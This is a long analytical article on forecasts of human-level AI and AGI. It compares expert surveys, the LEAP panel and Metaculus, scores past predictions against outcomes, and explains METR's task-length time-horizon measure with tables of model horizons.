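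Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But in almost any year, some respondents' curves are at practically 0% or 100%, and a single one of those can push the result to 0% or 100% too. Adamczewski therefore couldn't use this method without first deciding which extreme answers to make less extreme.

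The biggest change was to combine the HLMI answers with those about full automation of labour, the survey's other question about human-level AI.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

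(The published paper has 2116 where Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 only because the same answers were analysed differently. The later date is not necessarily the right one, since Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He more strongly recommends showing how much researchers disagree. In the combined analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average falls between these clusters, where there are few individual answers.

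### Every task or every job

The gap between the two milestones has been large in every round.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. The table follows the survey team's own paper.)

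The later dates for full automation are puzzling, because jobs are made up of tasks and respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This can't explain much of the gap unless researchers are very pessimistic. The forecasts for 2110 are 80% for HLMI and 50% for full automation. For the assumption to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that some disaster holds AI back for the rest of the century.

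The other difference looks more promising. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

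The survey also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own areas had come during their careers. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 2023 forecast of 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This somewhat favours the earlier date, but a typical area of AI could reach human-level performance well before all areas do.

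Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Yet the dates for 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have become more excited about AI in general without changing their minds much about what it would be able to do next. But the difference between the two revisions is smaller in proportional terms. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so one year cut the wait by a tenth or more, while the wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

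Older surveys aren't comparable enough to extend the series. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates resemble the later results but refer to a milestone that was much easier to meet. A 2019 survey by another team changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) against comparing most of that survey's results with the others.

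### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and members of the public.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, it is possible to see who changed their mind. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. After the same nine months of AI news, about 15% had raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% had lowered theirs by more than a level.

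The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as they get better with the help of AI. But a footnote to the results describes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best person in a profession is a harder target than the 90th percentile, so a panellist who had the footnote's version in mind would have had reason to give a later date.

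Superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The same wave included a much nearer milestone, an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The median expert and superforecaster forecasts therefore both put about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms good professionals in every office job. People with short timelines expect a far shorter gap, and this disagreement affects AGI forecasts more than the two-year difference between experts and superforecasters on the programming milestone.

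Experts on the panel also disagree a great deal with each other. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about whether, by 2040, AI will solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

### A forecast about other forecasters

In November 2025 critics objected to how the institute had reported one of the panel's early results. Panellists had considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress. They predicted what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute reported this as if experts gave the scenario a 23% chance.

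The average answer can be very different from the chance that most of the panel picks the rapid scenario. Suppose every panellist is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The average answer is 23%, but the chance that most of the panel picks the rapid scenario is zero. If panellists instead believe there is a 23% chance that AI takes off so clearly that everybody picks that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will, the average answer is again 23%. The data can't distinguish these cases.

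The institute changed both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, to match the question the panel had seen. A commenter on the announcement says a user called titotal played an important part in the correction.

The scenarios had also drawn criticism for problems that new wording can't fix. Each scenario combines many separate claims, and panellists pick the closest one even if they expect only some of its claims to come true. Someone who expects less progress than the slowest scenario describes still has to choose that one, so the size of the "slow" group doesn't show how many people expect hardly any progress.

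The AGI question avoids the mistake about percentages because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees, but panellists are still forecasting a vote. Using a vote means the institute doesn't have to find a judge, which is an advantage when executives have already announced AGI without a test. But panellists might vote yes too early out of enthusiasm, or keep voting no because the system still can't do some part of their own job. If a panellist is sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 but thinks their colleagues will take a decade to admit it, they should answer 2050.

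### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. On a question about a date, users enter a probability distribution and can change it at any time. The site combines everyone's current forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, so a burst of activity after a big announcement can shift the result even if most users haven't looked at the question for a year.

Its two main AGI questions each require a single system to meet four conditions, which pushes the dates later than people tend to expect. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met by some year, the chance of meeting all four would be 24% (0.7⁴) if they were independent. Because progress in AI would help with all of them, the actual chance would be between 24% and 70%. On the harder question, the robotics condition alone could delay the date until years after AI had taken over most desk work.

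According to 80,000 Hours, the median was about 50 years away when the harder question opened in 2020. Within about five years it had fallen, unevenly, to November 2031. In spring 2022, the median on the easier, "weakly general" question dropped by several years within weeks, as Google and OpenAI presented new models. The harder question's median later rose, reaching June 2033 by late October 2025.

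When a forecast's median moves later, part of the change may come from the passage of time rather than bad news about AI progress. The October 2025 forecast gave a 25% probability of AGI before October 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and forecasters have learned nothing else, the new median will be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, roughly 2038 or 2039. The median would have moved five or six years later in three years. For it to stay where it was, forecasters would have had to see some good news about AI in the meantime.

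### Comparing the dates

| | AI Impacts surveys | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Authors at six research venues | Invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Anyone who signs up |
| Effort | About a quarter of an hour, for dozens of questions | Monthly surveys | Anything from seconds to many hours |
| Assumption behind the date | No major disruption to science | Most panellists agree on AGI before 2100 | None |
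| Latest 50% date given above | 2042 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | June 2033 |

The assumptions make the dates look closer together or further apart than they are. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of a war or other disaster that stops AI research before 2042, the researchers' 50% chance of HLMI by then becomes about 43%. The panel's dates need a similar adjustment for the 20% chance that a majority never agrees on AGI this century. Metaculus users have to include both possibilities in their forecasts.

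Even after that, the order of the dates is strange, because the panel's definition should be easier to meet than HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost five times as much as a person. Yet the panel's experts expect it to be met eight years later than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expect HLMI, even though the panel answered more than a year later, after much further progress. The requirement for a commercial product and a majority vote could add a few years. The rest may come from the mix of people, since the panel includes economists and policy researchers, or from question format, which alone made a 17-year difference in the 2023 survey.

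Self-selection could help explain why Metaculus has the earliest date, even though its criteria require a robot. People who spend their free time forecasting AGI are probably more impressed by AI than the average published machine learning researcher. They may also have thought about the question for longer, so the difference isn't necessarily bias.

Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms offer little reward for getting the date right. AI Impacts pays survey respondents the same $50 whether their answers are careful or careless. Metaculus users compete for points, but someone who forecasts 2045 may have to wait until then to receive them. Reputation is probably a stronger incentive, and it can pull forecasters towards their peers' views.

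Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked and how AGI is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which some people would say current chatbots can already do. Since 52% of respondents also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is either here or less than five years away. Those beliefs are consistent for someone who expects the breakthrough soon, but make less sense for someone who thinks AGI already exists.

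### Reading the same news

Researchers, panellists and Metaculus users have all moved towards earlier dates since about 2020, with some reversals. Their errors are probably correlated, though, because they all saw ChatGPT come out and read the same charts, and many follow the same few forecasters. Metaculus users can see the site's combined forecast before they enter their own, and panellists can look it up.

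Statistics has a simple formula for what this does to the value of a crowd. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, a fairly weak correlation, the 2,778 researchers of the 2023 survey are worth about five independent forecasters. Inviting another 20,000 people would hardly help. Grace and colleagues make a related point about their own charts, where the margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. The larger sample gave a more precise measurement of what researchers think on average, but the researchers hadn't come any closer to agreeing with each other.

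The formula also applies to whole groups. If the errors of the three groups have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.15 independent groups, so the second and third add very little to the first. The correlation is unknown, and 0.8 may be too high given how different the dates are. Disagreement between the groups is some evidence that they aren't simply copying each other, but it also means that at least some of them are wrong by many years.

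Common sources aren't always a problem, because forecasters are right to move together in response to a solid measurement. None of the forecasts in the table reflected METR's November report on Anthropic, so the panel and Metaculus may both move to earlier dates once they take it into account.

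## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI about 17 years later than Metaculus users do, so it would help to know whose earlier forecasts of AI came true. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, dating back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third expected it in 15 to 25 years. The same range was common among predictions whose dates had already passed, so forecasters had often expected human-level AI in about twenty years for decades.

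One of the best-known results in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts' predicted dates looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace later found a mistake behind this result. The dataset didn't record who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column describing how each person reached their date. They accepted the correction.

The selection of predictions is a bigger problem. People who thought AI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date, so the collection probably has too many early dates. And until AGI arrives, only predictions whose dates have passed can be proven wrong. A 1970 prediction that AGI would take until 2100 can't be scored yet. In 2012, a list like this would therefore have shown a string of failed predictions whether AGI was ten years away or two hundred.

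### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

Predictions about narrower tasks are easier to score. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take before each of 32 tasks, such as transcribing speech or assembling Lego, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried, so he looked at which tasks researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

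Levermore judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks, and the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. He also calculated how they would have scored if they had been more or less optimistic. The last two rows below follow from his table of answers.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual answers | 0.21 |
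| Every task 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Every task 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every task 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| The same answers, shuffled at random among the tasks (average) | 0.27 |
| A 28% chance for every task | 0.22 |

(Levermore's summary gives 0.26 for "1.5 times later".)

The researchers were about right on the overall pace. They were worse at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first, since giving every task a 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored almost as well. AI achieved six tasks that counted as 10% forecasts, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and these six account for about 70% of the total penalty. AI didn't achieve four tasks with even odds: winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry.

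Levermore rounded probabilities down, which makes the researchers' forecasts look slightly worse than they were. If a task had a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10%. He also had to judge which tasks had been completed, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, he judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks.

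### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know the technology, but superforecasters have better overall forecasting records. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected.

Accounts differ on who did worst. Sarma and colleagues say that superforecasters from the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus community's were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different experts.

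The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172. Four concerned AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened:

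| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave AI's olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. One reason is that the Brier score differs little between two forecasts that are both badly wrong. On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' scores 0.95. The other reason is that most of the questions weren't about AI benchmarks.

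The experts did worse than superforecasters on some other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, so the AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism among experts about the technology they work on.

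Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, some of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen and others about quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

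Some of the superforecasters' pessimism about AI may have come from low expectations for investment. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, their answers imply that spending on AI training would grow by 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch AI's model. Over three years, spending would grow by about a third at 10% a year and about quadruple at 60%.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

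People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark results better in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. The site recruited 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. About a third of them also gave optional 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI published the results.

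| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
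| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the interval figure may reflect the earlier number.)

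The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

AI Digest's respondents gave intervals that held up well on the benchmarks, which isn't typical. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) describes a public quiz that asked for 90% intervals on AI questions. On one question, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. AI Digest's respondents had a similar problem with revenue.

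Their record on AI risk was also mixed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. All three happened, and together the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

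Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about two times in five. However, half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the comparison was mostly between people who expected it very soon and people who expected it in the 2030s. Few respondents thought it was fifty years away.

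### The panel, the company leaders and Todd

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts on more recent questions with about 18 months of progress. He found that most groups had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could score his own answers too.

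| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: hard programming-contest problems | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Software task that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | AI passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
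| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For three of Todd's own forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval, but two others were much too slow. He thinks this was partly because, in early 2025, he assumed a rate between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

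The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro after the panel had finished answering in December 2025, while Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of that year. A commenter on the institute's report says that GPT-5.2 solved 5 of the 15 problems in the hard set. On a set that size, 53% would be eight problems. Todd may be citing a different set, since the benchmark's problems change over time, or a different model or evaluation run. Neither source explains the gap.

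Either way, the 14% forecast proved too low almost immediately. The median expert hadn't expected AI to reach 33% until the end of 2030. But 14% is about two problems out of 15, so on the lower figure the experts missed by three problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is harder to check. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. By the same rule, a leader's prediction of AGI in two years would mean two to six years, a range that covers many different forecasts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata found instead that graded predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. These were notable public statements, and jessicata points out that people who expect AI to impress soon are more likely to make them.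 Todd's comparison relies more on the medians of groups who all answered the same questions.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Forecasters seem to have been furthest off about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is correct, AI solved a major open problem about 28 years earlier than the median researcher expected. When Todd wrote in October, the proof hadn't been formally validated, which he said could take several years.

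Until then, any score for these forecasts is provisional. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. If mathematicians accept the proof, his Brier score on the question will be 0.86. If they find a fatal error and no other AI proof succeeds in time, his score will be below 0.01.

Even without Navier–Stokes, the forecast of 2054 may be much too late. Todd describes the survey milestone as solving an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", and reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Some of those solutions could count if they hold up and the problems are hard enough. The median respondent to the 2016 survey was similarly cautious, giving AI a 10% chance of producing and proving top theorems by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066.

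Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted a result like this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If the proof holds, Schmidt deserves credit for that prediction, but forecasters would need to check his other predictions before trusting his next one.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

The scenario *AI 2027* gives dated figures for computing power, revenue and other measures, so its authors can estimate how fast the world is following it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress up to the end of 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group then stretches the scenario to match:

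months until an event = months in the scenario / pace

The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, begins around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin 32 months after publication, in December 2027.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors average by category to stop that topic from dominating. Without the categories, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the takeoff would begin in May 2027, seven months earlier.

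The group's predictions for 2025 had mixed accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published graph, which contained an error.

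By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from no longer grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, or the computing predictions for late 2025. The project's biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Its scenario also had China merging its leading AI projects, which hadn't happened.

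Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, was also well behind schedule. But in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's side called this figure an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly. The group had also lowered its estimate of the uplift when the scenario began, which makes progress since then look slower.

The scenario's early successes are weak evidence for its later claims. Astral Codex Ten points out that the early predictions mostly extended existing benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a disputed theory of AI improving itself.

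### From scores to AGI dates

Forecasters who did well on short-range questions disagree about AGI, which makes their track records less useful for judging timelines. One forecaster, who co-wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), lists several high finishes in forecasting contests, including first place for predicting the size of the US economy. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives her 2022 median date for transformative AI as 2040. That median implies a probability above 50% by 2043, while the first forecaster's paper gives a similar milestone less than 1%.

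Forecasters' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions also showed no link to their views of long-run risks, including risks from AI. Accurate short-range forecasters may not have a settled view of AGI either. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly.

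The number of scored questions can overstate the evidence because many of the errors are correlated. If each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the tournament are multiplied, the actual results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Someone who started with no preference between the groups would then be 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better. But multiplying is valid only if the four surprises were independent, and all of them came from language models improving faster than expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4, and the confidence falls to between 68% and 79%.

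Most of the graders also had a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, Todd grades himself, and the *State of AI Report* grades its own forecasts. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. Publishing the misses is to its credit, but the forecasts lack probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely or poor if they were likely. Some forecasts also stay open for years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

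Most of the recent forecasting errors concern test scores and revenue, and people who forecast those accurately might not forecast AI's wider effects accurately. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI have been right, but that the disruption others predicted hasn't appeared. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on growth or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected.

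Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so they support different corrections to AGI dates. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% about a year after his forecast, so progress he had spread over four or five years took about one. Shortening the expert panel's wait for AGI by the same factor would move its median from 2050 to about 2032. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, which supports moving AGI dates later.

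A correction that large would be a mistake, because a benchmark only has to reach 100%, and AGI requires abilities that FrontierMath doesn't test. Researchers' AGI dates also don't always change when their near-term forecasts do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found that dates for near-term milestones had moved substantially earlier since 2016, while dates for human-level AI hadn't changed significantly.

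Forecasters may also have already corrected for past errors. The panellists who gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026 could see how wrong many earlier forecasts had been, and moving their date again for the same errors would count them twice. Any further correction should depend on whether their latest forecasts are still too slow. The panel's programming forecasts from late 2025 were too slow, which justifies a modest shift towards earlier dates for capability milestones. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he changed his method at the end of 2025, so his old errors are a weaker reason to change his current forecasts.

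More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he has said so, that outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' forecast will have made that outcome only 1.09 times as likely as the experts' did, which is very little evidence for choosing between them.

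## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task length

FrontierMath scores had reached 94% by September 2026, so they can't rise much further. Researchers call this benchmark saturation, which happens when top systems score so high on a test that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. Extrapolating a trend in AI ability requires a measure that can keep rising. Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

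### How quickly a hard test saturates

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best model at the time scored about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026.

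Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so fourteen months isn't unusual. They also cite documented cases of test questions leaking into training data, which can raise scores without any gain in ability.

Near-perfect benchmark scores also give limited evidence of what a model can do. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, but a mathematician's job includes deciding which questions are worth a year's work. A saturated test can't show whether the best model only just solved the problems or could have solved much harder ones.

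### Measuring ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) avoids the 100% ceiling on benchmark scores by measuring how long a task can be before a model usually fails. METR's method has six steps.

1. Collect tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software, from a one-second question to a 30-hour project.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
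3. Have each model attempt each task about eight times, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve to each model's results that gives its chance of success at any task length.
5. Read off the lengths at which the chance is 50% and 80%. These are the model's time horizons.
6. Plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, and fit a straight line to the logarithms. Its slope gives the doubling time.

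The curve in step 4 is logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five gives a b of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 65% chance of success on an eight-hour task, 80% on a task of just over three hours, and 92% on a one-hour task.

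A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task may be far from 50%. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

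### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release, which expanded the task set to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
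| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

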